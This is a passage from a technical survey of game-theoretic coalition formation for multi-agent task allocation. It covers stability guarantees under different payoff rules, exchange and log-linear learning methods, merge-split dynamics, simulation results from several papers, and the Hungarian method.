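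The proof assumes only two conditions on the payoffs. An agent that joins a coalition must receive at least its marginal contribution, and the payoffs must add up to no more than the total utility. *Valid Utility Games with Information Sharing Constraints* (2022) defines a valid utility game by these two conditions and submodularity. When returns diminish, Shapley values meet both payoff conditions, and so do equal shares if the agents are interchangeable.

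When agents contribute different amounts, equal sharing can make the stable total much lower than the best one. Suppose agent 1 adds 10 to task A, and nine other agents, who can do only A, add 0.01 each. Agent 1 would get about 1 as one of ten members, so it prefers task B, where it gets 1.1 alone. The only stable total is then 1.19, while the best is 10.09. This happens even though the values add up and returns never increase, because agent 1's equal share of A is far below its marginal contribution.

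### An example that reaches one half

With marginal payoffs, a stable allocation cannot be guaranteed to reach more than half of the best total. Suppose agents 1 and 2 can each do task A, which is worth 1 however many agents do it, and only agent 1 can do task B, also worth 1. If agent 1 does A and agent 2 is idle, the total is 1. This allocation is stable because neither agent gains by moving: agent 2 would add nothing to A, and agent 1 would earn 1 on either task. The best total is 2, with agent 1 on B and agent 2 on A.

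Agent 1 need not be indifferent for this to happen. If B were worth 0.99, agent 1 would strictly prefer A, and the ratio would be 1/1.99. The total falls short because agent 1 occupies the only task agent 2 can do, and agent 1's marginal payoff doesn't reflect that agent 2 could replace it.

Making agents care about the team's total utility doesn't improve the worst-case guarantee. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) gives this example for players whose payoffs mix their own gain with the total, and proves that the guarantee for valid utility games remains one half whatever the mixture. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) notes that giving every agent the full total as its payoff leads to the same price of anarchy as marginal payoffs, because the same allocations are stable under both.

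### Half the best total before the switching ends

Augustine, Chen and colleagues (2010), in *Dynamics of Profit-Sharing Games*, show that a team with marginal payoffs can get close to half the best total quickly, even if it takes very long to settle. If the allocation isn't stable yet, an agent in step 3 might gain by switching, so the final inequality becomes

U(Π*) ≤ 2U(Π) + the sum of the gains that each agent could make by moving

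When U(Π) is below half the best total, U(Π*), at least one agent can therefore raise its payoff by [U(Π*) − 2U(Π)]/n or more. If the agent with the largest available gain always moves next, each move closes at least 2/n of the remaining gap between the current total and half the best total. After (n/2) × ln(1/ε) moves, rounded up, the total is at least (1 − ε)/2 of the best. A team of 20 needs at most 24 such moves to reach 45 per cent of the best total.

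A team that starts idle can do better still. Augustine and colleagues analyse a payment rule based on seniority, in which each member of a coalition receives the value it added when it joined. Later arrivals can't reduce that payment. If every agent starts idle and takes its best task in turn, no agent gains by moving again, and the total utility is at least half the best possible. Agents that follow the marginal order make the same first choices, because an idle agent also picks the task to which it adds most. They may switch afterwards, but each switch raises the total.

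### Costs and budgets

The guarantee assumes that an extra agent never lowers a coalition's value, which is often false when the value is net of costs. Suppose a site is worth 10, and the cost of flying there is 9 for drone 1 and 1 for drone 2. If drone 1 is already there, the total is 1. This allocation is stable because drone 2 would add a cost of 1 and no value by joining, and drone 1 would lose 1 by leaving. The best total is 9, with drone 2 at the site and drone 1 idle. Other costs can make the ratio of the stable total to the best total arbitrarily small, even though returns still diminish.

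The guarantee that a stable allocation reaches at least half the best total utility doesn't cover the drone model of Lu and colleagues, because that model includes flying costs and its revenue falls when too many drones join. Yang and colleagues' rewards satisfy both of the guarantee's assumptions as long as the shared budget doesn't restrict any agent.

Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Compensation Design*, keep a guarantee in the presence of costs by treating them differently. A platform with a budget B pays contributors, each of whom decides only whether to take part. The platform doesn't know their costs. If S is the group that takes part, member i receives

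B × [v(S) − v(S ∖ {i})] / v(S)

The benchmark is the most valuable group whose costs fit within the budget. The agents' costs only limit which groups can be the benchmark and don't reduce v(S).

In a stable allocation, an agent that stays out expects a payment no higher than its cost cᵢ, so joining would raise v(S) by at most a fraction (cᵢ/B)/(1 − cᵢ/B). If no cost exceeds a fraction λ of the budget B, these limits add up to at most 1/(1 − λ) over the members of the best group, because their costs together don't exceed B. The best value is then at most 1 + 1/(1 − λ) times the stable one, so a stable allocation achieves at least (1 − λ)/(2 − λ) of the best value. If no cost exceeds a tenth of the budget, that is about 47 per cent.

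Anagnostides and colleagues also prove that no fixed payment rule that ignores costs can guarantee more than half of the best allocation's value, even when every agent's cost is tiny compared with the budget. Dividing the budget by Shapley values can leave the group with no stable outcome, while a stable outcome always exists under their marginal rule. If an extra contributor can lower the platform's value, a broad class of natural payment rules gives no guarantee.

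### GRAPE's two guarantees

Jang and colleagues' swarm framework, GRAPE, doesn't use marginal payoffs, and the total is the sum of the agents' individual payoffs. Jang and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4 that a stable allocation has at least half the best total if two conditions hold:

- Each agent's payoff on a task never rises when another agent joins it.
- The members' payoffs on a task never add up to less after another agent joins.

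The proof combines a stable allocation with a best one. It merges the two coalitions assigned to each task, so an agent with different tasks in the two allocations appears twice. By the second condition, the total utility of the merged coalitions is at least the best total. Agents in their stable positions earn no more than they did in the stable allocation, because their coalitions have grown. An added copy earns no more than the agent would get if it alone switched to that task, which is no more than it earns in the stable allocation, because that allocation is stable. The merged total, and therefore the best total, is at most twice the stable total.

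The condition that equal shares never rise as agents join covers some cases that submodularity excludes. For example, if one agent produces 1 on a task, two produce 1 in total and three produce 1.4, the third agent adds more than the second, which violates submodularity, but equal shares still fall from 1 to 0.5 to 0.47.

The second condition again rules out many problems with costs. Suppose ten robots can work on a task worth 1, which they share equally, and reaching it costs each robot 0.09. All ten join, because each still gains 0.01 from a tenth share. Their total utility is 0.1, whereas a single robot working alone would have produced 0.91.

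For such problems Jang and colleagues have another bound, Theorem 3, which an operator can calculate once the team has settled. For each task, take the largest value, over every agent i and every possible group size p, of

p × [agent i's payoff there in a group of p − agent i's payoff there if it were a member now]

The sum of these values, λ, is the most the team could have lost by settling on this allocation. The stable total J is therefore at least J/(J + λ) of the best total.

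In the two-site example with equal shares and both agents on A, J is 10. The largest value for site A is 1 × (10 − 5) = 5, from a group of one, and the largest for site B is 0. The bound is therefore 10/(10 + 5), or 67 per cent, and the true ratio is 71 per cent. For the ten robots, λ is 0.9 and the bound is 10 per cent, compared with a true ratio of 11 per cent. Calculating the bound requires every agent's payoff function, which no single agent in the swarm has.

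### A crowd on one task

Equal shares can bring the total close to half even when nobody has any costs. Let one task be worth 1 however many agents do it, and let n − 1 other tasks be worth 1/n each. If all n agents are on the task worth 1, each earns 1/n. None would gain by leaving, so the allocation is stable with a total of 1. The best allocation has one agent on every task, with a total of

1 + (n − 1)/n = 2 − 1/n

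The crowded allocation achieves 67 per cent of the best total utility with two agents, 53 per cent with ten, and just over 50 per cent with 100. If the small tasks are worth slightly less than 1/n, crowding is the only stable allocation, so with many agents even the best stable allocation achieves only about half of the best total. If agents were paid their marginal contributions instead, everyone in the crowd would earn 0, and all but one would leave for the empty tasks.

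Shapley values are equal shares here because the agents are interchangeable. Augustine and colleagues prove that with diminishing returns, Shapley payoffs guarantee at least 1/(2 − 1/n) of the best total, which is the ratio in this example.

### GRAPE in simulation

In simulations published in 2018, Jang and colleagues tested how often a swarm comes close to these worst cases. They placed 12 agents and 3 tasks at random and ran 100 instances for each of two kinds of task. They found the best allocation by brute force, searching about 16.8 million allocations (four choices for each of 12 agents). The stable allocation's total utility was near the best in almost every instance.

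In both kinds, the agents on a task shared its reward equally and paid for their own travel. For one kind, the reward kept rising with the number of agents, but by less each time. For the other, it peaked at a desired number of agents and then fell. Jang and colleagues set the desired numbers in proportion to the peak rewards and made them add up to about the size of the team. If every task has its desired number, all agents therefore earn nearly the same before travel costs, and any agent that moved would push its new task over the desired number. Apart from travel and rounding, this setup guaranteed that the best allocation in these runs was stable, so the good results are weak evidence about tasks whose rewards and team sizes don't match in this way.

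Brute-force search was infeasible for larger teams, so Jang and colleagues calculated the lower bound from Theorem 3 instead. This bound averaged above 60 to 70 per cent for teams of 80 to 320 agents on 20 tasks, and for 160 agents on 5 to 20 tasks. The actual ratios must be at least that high, but the simulations don't show how much higher.

### Payoffs designed for a better worst case

An engineer who can choose the payoffs may be able to guarantee more than half. Marden and Wierman (2013), in *Distributed Welfare Games*, study how to choose payoffs so that stable allocations exist and are efficient. The clearest case is covering problems, where a task yields its full value as soon as one agent does it, as with the two sites to photograph.

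Let f(k) be the fraction of a task's value that each agent receives when k agents are on it. Equal shares have f(k) = 1/k, and marginal payoffs have f(1) = 1 and 0 for larger groups. Martin Gairing proved that the best achievable guarantee in covering games is 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent, and found a payoff rule that reaches it, according to *Tractable mechanisms for computing near-optimal utility functions* (2021). For large teams, each value follows from the one before:

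f(1) = 1 and f(k + 1) = k × f(k) − 1/(e − 1)

| Agents on the task | Marginal payoff | Equal share | Designed payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.418 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.254 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.180 |

This pattern follows from adding up the stability conditions, as in the proof of the half guarantee. If x is the largest value of k × f(k) − f(k + 1) over all group sizes k, a stable allocation has at least 1/(1 + x) of the best total. With marginal payoffs, x is 1 × 1 − 0 = 1, which gives half. With equal shares, x is just below 1 in a large team, so the guarantee is just above half. The designed payoffs make k × f(k) − f(k + 1) equal to 1/(e − 1), about 0.582, for every group size, which gives 1/1.582, or about 63 per cent.

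In the example where agent 1 blocks agent 2, the designed payoffs remove the block. Agent 2 now gets 0.418 for joining agent 1 on A, so it joins. This lowers agent 1's payoff to 0.418 too, so agent 1 moves to B, where it earns 1. The total rises to 2.

But under the designed payoffs, an agent can gain from a move that lowers the total. If A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.4, an agent alone on B will leave to join the agent on A, where it gets 0.418 instead of 0.4. The total falls from 1.4 to 1, and both agents stay on A. Marginal payoffs would have kept them apart. The designed payoffs therefore give a better guarantee for the worst stable allocation, but they allow moves that lower the total, and the best allocation may be unstable.

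| Payoff rule | Guaranteed share of the best total | Every switch raises the total | Best allocation always stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 1/2 | Yes | Yes |
| Seniority | 1/2 | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley value | 1/(2 − 1/n) | No | No |
| Designed payoffs, covering problems | 1 − 1/e | No | No |

All four guarantees assume diminishing returns, values that never fall when an agent joins, and agents that know where the others are.

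*Tractable mechanisms* extends the designed payoffs to tasks whose value depends on the number of agents and has diminishing returns. The guarantee is 1 − c/e, where the curvature c measures how steeply returns diminish. The curvature is 0 if each agent adds as much as the first, and 1 if the last agent adds nothing. At c = 0.5 the guarantee is about 82 per cent. For other task values, *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden, 2018) expresses the search for the best payoffs as a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. The second part of that work gives exact guarantees for equal shares and marginal payoffs when returns diminish.

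### Agents that cannot see one another

Designed payoffs lose their advantage in covering problems if even one agent can't observe another's choice. Singh and Brown (2026) prove in *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games* that no payoff rule can then guarantee more than half of the best total. Suppose agent 1 can do A or B, each worth 1, and agent 2 can do only A. If agent 1 can't see agent 2's choice, the two tasks look identical to it under any payoff rule, so it may choose A, for a total of 1 instead of the possible 2.

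Marginal payoffs still guarantee half of the best total utility in covering problems if, in every pair of agents, at least one can see the other. The guarantee weakens when some agents can't see anyone, even though the rest can see them. With b such agents in a team of n, the best possible guarantee is 1/(1 + b) or 1/n, whichever is larger, and marginal payoffs achieve it. For example, with two such agents in a team of ten, the guarantee is a third.

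Covering problems are the extreme case of diminishing returns. Singh and Brown also calculated guarantees for tasks where j agents produce jᵈ times the value of one. At d = 0.75, the guarantee stayed above half of the best possible value even when no agent could see the others' choices, because a duplicate agent still adds substantial value. The payoffs designed for full information also stayed close to the best after some agents could no longer see the others, so an engineer wouldn't have to redesign them after each radio failure.

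### Tasks that need a team

The assumption of diminishing returns excludes jobs that need several agents at once, which are the jobs for which agents most need coalitions. Suppose task A is worth 10, but only if two agents do it, and task B is worth 1 for each agent on it. If both agents are on B, the total is 2, and neither moves because an agent alone on A would get nothing. The best total is 10, so this stable allocation reaches 20 per cent of it. If A were worth 1,000, it would reach 0.2 per cent. *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics* (2013) notes that without submodularity, the formal term for diminishing returns, the worst stable allocation may not reach any constant fraction of the best, even if each player gets its marginal contribution.

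The proof of the half guarantee adds the members of a best coalition one at a time, and that step fails here. Each agent would add 0 to A by joining alone, so neither agent's calculation includes the 10 they would add together. Both would stay on A if they were already there.

Changing the payoffs can't fix this in general. Singh and Brown consider tasks on which each extra agent adds at least as much as the one before. If n agents on a task produce w(n) times as much as one agent, no payoff rule can guarantee more than n/w(n) of the best total. When a pair produces ten times as much as one agent, the limit is 20 per cent. Equal shares reach the limit when every agent can see the others, and a rule that gives each agent the value of doing the task alone reaches it without communication. If a lone agent produces nothing, as on task A, the guarantee is zero under any rule. A payoff large enough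 to draw a first agent to A could also draw agents to different team tasks, where each would wait for a partner.

Hasan's payments by pair values don't need diminishing returns, and they limit the loss for one stable allocation, the one in which the participants earn the most. Its total utility is at least what the participants would earn in the best allocation. Hasan concludes that it falls short of the best total by at most the amount the coordinator would keep in the best allocation. If the coordinator would keep 2 out of 20, the shortfall is at most 2. The switching may end at a different stable allocation, to which this limit doesn't apply. Some loss can also be unavoidable. Hasan constructs a case with three participants in which the best allocation pairs two of them, but the only stable allocation puts all three together.

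When a task needs several skills, the guarantee depends on how many. Gourvès and Monaco (2024), in *Nash Stability in Hedonic Skill Games*, study coalitions that perform every task for which their members have the skills, so different coalitions may each do the same task and earn its value. The members split that value equally among the required skills, and then among the holders of each skill. With one skill per agent and at most two coalitions, the worst stable allocation has the following share of the best total:

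| Most skills any task needs | Guaranteed share of the best total |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/5 |
| 4 or more | None |

When the agents split into two coalitions, the guarantee falls to zero once a task needs four skills. Suppose each of four agents has one of the skills and they split two and two. An agent that changes sides makes a group of three, which still can't do the task, so nobody gains by moving and the total stays at 0. With three skills, one coalition always has at least two of the agents, and the remaining agent can complete the group by joining them. If the agents may form any number of coalitions, the guarantee is already zero at three skills, because three agents working alone can't complete the group with a single move. With two skills, the guarantee is at most 2/n, so it shrinks towards zero as the team grows.

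## Getting out of a poor stable allocation

In the earlier example with a stable total of 11, agent 1 earns 10 on task A and agent 2 earns 1 on task B. They would produce 17 if they swapped tasks, but the total falls after the first move, whichever agent makes it. To reach 17, either both agents have to move at once or one of them has to accept a temporary loss.

### Exchanging two agents

Under an exchange rule, agent i in coalition C and agent k in coalition D trade places if the two coalitions are worth more afterwards:

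v((C ∖ {i}) ∪ {k}) + v((D ∖ {k}) ∪ {i}) > v(C) + v(D)

In the example, the left side is 9 + 8 = 17 and the right side is 11, so the agents make the exchange. Every exchange raises total utility, so a team that mixes exchanges with moves under the marginal order must eventually stop at an allocation that no single move or exchange can improve.

Yang and colleagues added exchanges to their method because of the shared budget. In an earlier example, agent 1 earned 5 and used the whole budget of 10, so agent 2 couldn't start a different task worth 8. Suppose instead that agent 2 would earn its 8 on agent 1's task, also at a cost of 10. A single move still can't help, but the two agents can trade places. The exchange removes agent 1's cost as it adds agent 2's, so the team's spending stays at 10 while the total rises from 5 to 8.

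An exchange wouldn't help if agent 2 could earn its 8 only on the other task, because agent 2 would take over a task where it is useless.

Yang and colleagues' formula for an exchange adds the two agents' payoffs to the coalition values on each side. If the payoffs on the left are what the agents would receive after the exchange, the formula reduces to the condition above. In their formula for single moves, however, an agent's payoff in a coalition it hasn't joined has to be 0. If a programmer carried that convention over to exchanges, the agents in the example would compare 17 with 22 and refuse an exchange that adds 6 to the total.

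An agent looking for an exchange has to consider possible partners as well as tasks, and it needs to know the partners' skills and costs. A team of 900 agents has 404,550 possible pairs. Yang and colleagues reduce the work by having an agent look for an exchange only when no single move would help, and only on tasks it can do.

*A Multiagent Path Search Algorithm for Large-Scale Coalition Structure Generation* (2025) breaks an exchange of two agents into four steps. The first agent splits from its coalition and merges with the other agent's coalition, then the second agent does the same in the opposite direction. The algorithm evaluates each allocation it passes through in case one is better. Agents that follow the marginal order often couldn't make this exchange, because one of the steps may lower the total.

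Other recent methods also use exchanges. *A Distributed Clustering Algorithm based on Coalition Game for Intelligent Vehicles* (2025) adds a two-way switch because merging and splitting coalitions can get stuck late in the process. In *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Robot Task Allocation With Strongly Coupled Inter-Robot Rewards* (2025), each robot has an ordered list of tasks and can bid for a task on another robot's list. If robot 1 takes task 3 from robot 2, robot 2 receives the task that robot 1 had at that point in its own list.

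### Replacing agents when tasks have strict requirements

Exchanges are also useful when every task must be done and has minimum requirements. *Decentralized Coalition Structure Formation for Interdependent Tasks Allocation* (Ahmadoun, Bonzon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with four agents and two tasks. One task needs an ordinary camera. The other needs at least two agents, with an ordinary and a thermal camera between them. At most three agents may work in total, and there are limits on energy and distance. Only two allocations meet all the requirements, with scores of 0.70 and 0.75. One exchange leads from the first to the second, but any single move breaks a requirement.

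In their method, the agents pass a token that carries the current allocation and what the agents have learned about one another. During the first round, each agent that receives the token uses a constraint solver to look for an allocation that meets all the requirements. If the round ends without one, no such allocation exists. In later rounds, the agent holding the token considers three kinds of change:

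- It moves to another task.
- It takes another agent's place, and that agent becomes idle.
- It trades places with another agent.

The method adopts a change only if the score of the whole allocation rises and all requirements still hold. The agents stop once the token has gone round without an improvement. The method is anytime, meaning the operator can stop it early and use the best allocation so far.

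Ahmadoun and colleagues simulated drones inspecting ships in a port, with 5 to 100 drones, 2 to 20 tasks and 200 scenarios for each combination. They scored allocations from 0 to 1. The first allocation averaged between 0.44 and 0.59, depending on the team size and number of tasks, and later changes to the allocation raised the average to between 0.61 and 0.79. A central solver averaged 0.78 to 0.86. The drones' final scores were 71 to 93 per cent of the solver's, and the percentages were lowest in the largest teams.

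The changes added at most 30 seconds to the running time, while finding the first allocation took up to 1,044 seconds. The central solver was faster overall in 10 of the 14 combinations, but it had a limit of 1,200 seconds, so its scores are not always the best possible.

### Log-linear learning

Instead of moving in pairs, agents can occasionally accept a loss. In log-linear learning, a randomly chosen agent takes a turn while all the others stay where they are. It calculates its payoff u for each option and chooses option a with probability

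p(a) = e^(β·u(a)) / (sum of e^(β·u(b)) over all its options b)

The parameter β ≥ 0 controls how strongly the agent favours higher payoffs. At β = 0, the agent is equally likely to choose any option. When β is large, it almost always chooses the best one. Some papers, including *Path to Stochastic Stability* (2018), use T = 1/β instead.

In the example with totals of 11 and 17, the easiest way out is for agent 2 to leave B for A. It earns 1 on B and would add nothing on A, so the total falls to 10. Agent 1 can then gain 7 by moving to B, which brings the total to 17. If agent 2 chooses only between the two tasks, it moves to A on 27 per cent of its turns at β = 1 and on 0.7 per cent at β = 5.

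If the payoffs have an exact potential Φ and β stays fixed, the probability of finding the team in allocation Π after many turns approaches

e^(β·Φ(Π)) / (sum of e^(β·Φ(Π′)) over all allocations Π′)

wherever the team started. Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games*, credit this formula to Blume (1993). As β grows, the probability of an allocation with the highest potential approaches 1.

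The claim that log-linear learning finds the best allocation therefore involves two limits. The number of turns goes to infinity first, with β fixed, and then β goes to infinity. Neither limit tells an engineer how good the allocation will be after, for instance, 1,000 turns. The example shows the problem:

| β | Long-run probability of the best allocation | Average turns before the team leaves the allocation worth 11 |
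|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 41% | 2 |
| 1 | 99.6% | 6 |
| 5 | Over 99.9% | 300 |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 44,000 |

A large β makes the best allocation almost certain in the long run, but also keeps the team in a poor allocation for longer. Here β = 1 works well, but an engineer would have to know the payoffs to choose it.

Maddux and colleagues prove the first upper bound on the number of turns needed to guarantee a near-best average that covers potential games in general. Suppose ten agents have four options each, payoffs and the potential lie between 0 and 1, and the second-best allocation is just over 0.05 below the best. To guarantee an average within 0.1 of the best, their theorem requires a β of about 350 and more than 10⁶⁰⁰ turns. There are only about a million allocations, so a computer could check them all one by one. The team may be much quicker than the theorem guarantees, but the theorem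 doesn't give a useful guarantee for a short run. Maddux and colleagues note that, in general, the time has to grow exponentially with the number of agents, because finding a near-best allocation is NP-complete. If the agents are interchangeable, their bound grows only polynomially.

The formula also favours the allocation with the highest potential. With marginal payoffs, the potential equals the total utility, so this allocation also has the highest total, but with other payoffs it may not. In the two-site example with equal shares, the potential is highest when both agents choose A, so a large β makes that allocation, worth 10, more likely than the allocations worth 14.

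The standard result also assumes that an agent can choose any of its options on every turn. If a robot can only move to neighbouring sites, the allocation that occurs most often in the long run may not have the highest potential, according to *From Game-theoretic Multi-agent Log Linear Learning to Reinforcement Learning* (2018). In a variant called binary log-linear learning, the agent picks one available option at random and chooses between that option and its present one. This corrects the problem if agents can get from any option to any other in steps and can undo each step. The variant also needs only two payoffs per turn.

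### The experiments of Yang and colleagues

Yang and colleagues combine exchanges with a version of log-linear learning in which β depends on cost:

β = β₀ × (Δc / Δc_max) + ln(λt + 1) / κ

Here Δc is the money a move would save, Δc_max is the largest possible saving, t is the number of iterations so far, and β₀, λ and κ are constants. The first term favours cheaper options. The second grows over time, so the choices become greedier. Suppose that at the start, with β₀ = 1, an agent can choose between a payoff of 3 with no saving and a payoff of 2 with half the largest saving. The weights are e⁰ = 1 and e¹ ≈ 2.7, so it has a 73 per cent chance of choosing the lower payoff. The long-run formula doesn't apply to this rule, because it requires the same β for every option.

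Their published pseudocode also leaves out the main feature of log-linear learning, which is that agents sometimes accept a temporary loss. Instead, an agent discards every move it doesn't strictly prefer and every exchange that fails their test, then chooses at random among the remaining improvements. The process must end because total utility keeps rising, but it can end at any allocation that no permitted move or exchange improves.

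Yang and colleagues ran every method ten times on each of six scenarios, which had 150 to 900 agents and three agents for every task. Each task required 5 to 10 skills and earned the best score in each among its assigned agents. Each agent had up to 10 skills, with scores from 1 to 10, and could do 10 to 20 per cent of the tasks. An agent's cost ranged from 1 to 20, depending on the task.

| Method compared with the full one | How much higher the full method's average was |
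|---|---|
| Without exchanges | 12–29% |
| Without the cost-aware random choice | 3–8% |
| Best response, where a random agent makes its best move | 2–6% |
| Better reply, where an agent makes a random improving move or stays | 1–2% |
| Greedy choice by cost efficiency | 5–15% |

These percentages are relative to the weaker method. With 150 agents, the full method averaged 1,034.9 and the version without exchanges averaged 803.5, a gain of 29 per cent from exchanges. Relative to the full method, the version without exchanges was 22 per cent lower.

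The table for the first two comparisons lists team sizes of 150 to 900 agents, while the table for the last three lists 50 to 300. The full method has identical averages in both tables, so they must describe the same runs. There were three agents per task, so the smaller figures are probably task counts.

Plain best response also earned 9 to 25 per cent more than the version without exchanges. With exchanges but without the cost-aware choice, the method did slightly worse than best response in five scenarios and about the same in the sixth. So the gap of 12 to 29 per cent reflects how much this method depends on exchanges, and adding them to best response might help much less. This may be because the cost-aware choice fills the budget early with low-cost agents that contribute little, and exchanges then replace them.

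The team spent 97 to 99 per cent of its budget even without exchanges, so the exchanges helped mainly by putting better agents on the tasks. They roughly doubled the computing time for teams of up to 750 agents, but the largest team still needed only about 11 seconds. Yang and colleagues write that the cost-aware choice cut computing time by at least 20 per cent, but the savings in their table range from 16 to 59 per cent.

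In further tests with 600 agents, exchanges helped most when the budget was tight, and the cost-aware choice helped more once the budget exceeded 5 per task. The greedy method slightly beat the full method when each agent's costs hardly varied between tasks. The original greedy method assumes that an agent costs the same on every task, so Yang and colleagues gave it each agent's average cost. This put it at a disadvantage in the main comparison.

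In the smallest scenario tested by Yang and colleagues, the full method's average total was at most 93 per cent of the best possible. They did not compute the best allocation, but one run of the better-reply method reached 1,113, so the best total is at least that high. The full method averaged 1,034.9.

### Moving in groups

An exchange leaves the sizes of both coalitions unchanged, so it can't help two agents on small jobs who should both move to a job that needs a pair. *Collaborative Decision-Making and the k-Strong Price of Anarchy in Common Interest Games* (Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues, 2023) studies a rule that lets groups of up to k agents change tasks together if this raises total utility. When k is 1, this is the marginal order. When k is the number of agents, the whole team chooses together and finds the best allocation. Between these extremes, the worst-case guarantee for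 covering problems rises with k.

The number of combinations also grows quickly with group size. With 20 agents and 15 tasks, there are 300 ways to assign a task to one agent, 42,750 ways to assign tasks to a pair, and about 3.8 million ways to assign tasks to a group of three.

Ferguson and colleagues simulated 25 agents sharing 100 resources, with groups of one to five agents choosing together, and ran each group size 100 times. Larger groups reached higher totals in fewer turns and reached the highest totals much more regularly. But each turn took more computation for larger groups, and small groups reached moderate totals with less computation overall.

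Every group here judges a move by total utility, so no group can improve an allocation that has the highest total. If agents care about their own payoffs instead, an allocation that no group can improve may not exist. Suppose there are three agents, and one alone is worth 2, any pair is worth 5, and all three together are worth 6. A coalition can divide its value as it likes. If two agents form a pair, one of them gets at most 2.5. The third agent can offer that one 2.6 to form a new pair, and keep 2.4 instead of the 2 it gets alone. The agent left behind can then do the same.

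*Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026) looks for outcomes where groups can gain as little as possible on average by deviating, and proves that finding such an outcome is NP-hard.

### Merging and splitting coalitions

*A Generic Approach to Coalition Formation*, by Apt and Witzel, uses two rules that move whole coalitions. Several coalitions merge if the members prefer to be together, and one coalition splits if they prefer to be apart. If the preference is for a higher total, the conditions for coalitions T₁, …, Tₖ are:

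- merge if v(T₁ ∪ … ∪ Tₖ) > v(T₁) + … + v(Tₖ)
- split if v(T₁) + … + v(Tₖ) > v(T₁ ∪ … ∪ Tₖ)

Other preferences work too, as long as they are transitive, never rank a division above itself, and are monotonic, meaning that improvements in separate groups also improve the whole. The average value of a coalition is not monotonic. For example, one coalition worth 3 has a higher average than four worth 2 each, and four worth 1 each have a higher average than one worth 0. But the two higher-average divisions combined average 1.4, while the two lower-average divisions combined average 1.6.

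Under preferences that pass these tests, merging and splitting always end, but the result can depend on the order of the steps. *Stable partitions in coalitional games* (Apt and Radzik, 2006) gives an example in which agents 1 and 2 are worth 1 together, agents 1 and 3 are worth 2 together, and every other group is worth 0. If agents 1 and 2 merge first, no merge or split raises the total above 1. A single switch, with agent 1 leaving agent 2 to join agent 3, would raise it to 2. Merge and split rules can therefore get stuck where the switch rule would not, and the reverse is also true.

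Apt and Witzel prove that every sequence of merges and splits ends in the same division P if P meets two conditions. When the preference is for a higher total, they are:

1. Any two separate groups inside the same coalition of P are worth more together than apart.
2. Any group T with members from different coalitions of P is worth less than its parts, divided as in P. In symbols, v(T) < the sum of v(Pᵢ ∩ T) over all coalitions Pᵢ in P.

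P then has a higher total than any other division. These conditions are strict, and some teams have no such P. With the values of 2, 5 and 6 from the bargaining example, the best total is 7, from a pair and a single agent. This division fails the second condition because the single agent and one member of the pair would be worth 5 together but only 4 apart. If all the agents start alone, any of the three pairs can form first, so there are three possible outcomes, all worth 7.

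The rules also need adjusting for task allocation. As Ahmadoun and colleagues point out, when every task has its own coalition, the number of tasks fixes the number of coalitions, so merging has no role. An engineer could instead value each group by the best untaken task it could do. Two robots carrying small packages worth 2 each would then merge to carry a medium package worth 6. But a group's value would depend on which tasks the others had taken, so coalitions would no longer be independent.

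Splitting can also take a lot of computation. There are 511 ways to divide ten agents into two groups, and 115,974 ways to divide them into two or more.

*Split-Merge Dynamics for Shapley-Fair Coalition Formation* (Zhu and Han, 2026) reduces this work by splitting a coalition only when some member has a negative Shapley value. Those members leave to work alone. The rest stay together unless one of them now has a negative Shapley value, in which case they all separate. Coalitions then merge in pairs whenever this raises total utility. Shapley values take a lot of computation, so Zhu and Han suggest estimating them by sampling.

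Merging groups and removing agents with negative Shapley values can undo each other. Suppose each of three agents is worth 0 alone, agents 1 and 2 together are worth 0, agent 3 with only one of the others is worth −10, and all three together are worth 1. In the group of three, the Shapley values are 2, 2 and −3, so agent 3 has to leave and the total falls from 1 to 0. The next merge brings agent 3 back and raises the total to 1 again. Zhu and Han aim for a final division in which no agent has a negative Shapley value and no merge would help, but to guarantee that the team reaches such a division, they need a condition that excludes merges like this one.

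### Choosing better moves or a better start

*Heterogeneous AAV Logistics Task Allocation* uses a policy trained by reinforcement learning to pick a task for a drone. The drone adds the task to its schedule, or drops it if it is already there, but only if the change lowers the total cost. To prevent endless repetition, the method also keeps a list of earlier allocations that the team can't return to, though the list isn't needed for this because every change lowers the cost. The learned policy may lead the team to a better stable allocation, but the team can't accept a temporary rise in cost to reach one.

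The team can also start from a better allocation. Under the marginal order every switch raises the total, so a team that starts at 80 per cent of the best total can't end below that. Hasan uses the same idea for his payments based on pair values. Finding the division with the highest potential is equivalent to correlation clustering, a known problem with approximate methods. The coordinator first runs one of these methods, and the participants then switch until nobody wants to move. Each switch raises the potential, so the final division has at least as high a potential as the starting one.

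The guarantee for total utility is weaker and depends on how much value the coordinator keeps and on the size of the negative pair values. The coordinator also has to know all the pair values before computing the starting point.

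## Comparison with centralised assignment

In Hasan's scheme, the coordinator computes only a starting division, and the participants then switch coalitions on their own. A coordinator that knows every value could instead compute the whole allocation and send each agent its task. How hard this is to compute depends on whether a task's value changes with the combination of agents working on it.

### One agent per task

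If each task takes one agent, a planner needs only a table of every agent's score on every task. It has to give each agent a different task so that the total score is as high as possible. The Hungarian method, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, always finds the best assignment in polynomial time.

The method gives each agent and each task a number. For every agent-task pair, the two numbers must add up to at least the pair's score, so the sum of all the numbers is an upper limit on the total of any assignment. In the earlier example with totals of 11 and 17, agent 1 scores 10 on A and 8 on B, and agent 2 scores 9 on A and 1 on B.

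1. Each agent starts with its highest score and each task with 0. The numbers are 10 and 9 for the agents, which gives an upper limit of 19.
2. The method looks for an assignment that uses only exact pairs, whose numbers add up to exactly their score. Here the exact pairs are agent 1 with A and agent 2 with A, so both agents need the same task.
3. It lowers both agents' numbers and raises A's number by the smallest amount that makes another pair exact. That amount is 2, and the new pair is agent 1 with B. The agents now have 8 and 7, A has 2 and B has 0.
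4. Agent 1 can now take B and agent 2 can take A, for a total of 17. The numbers also add up to 17, so no assignment can do better.

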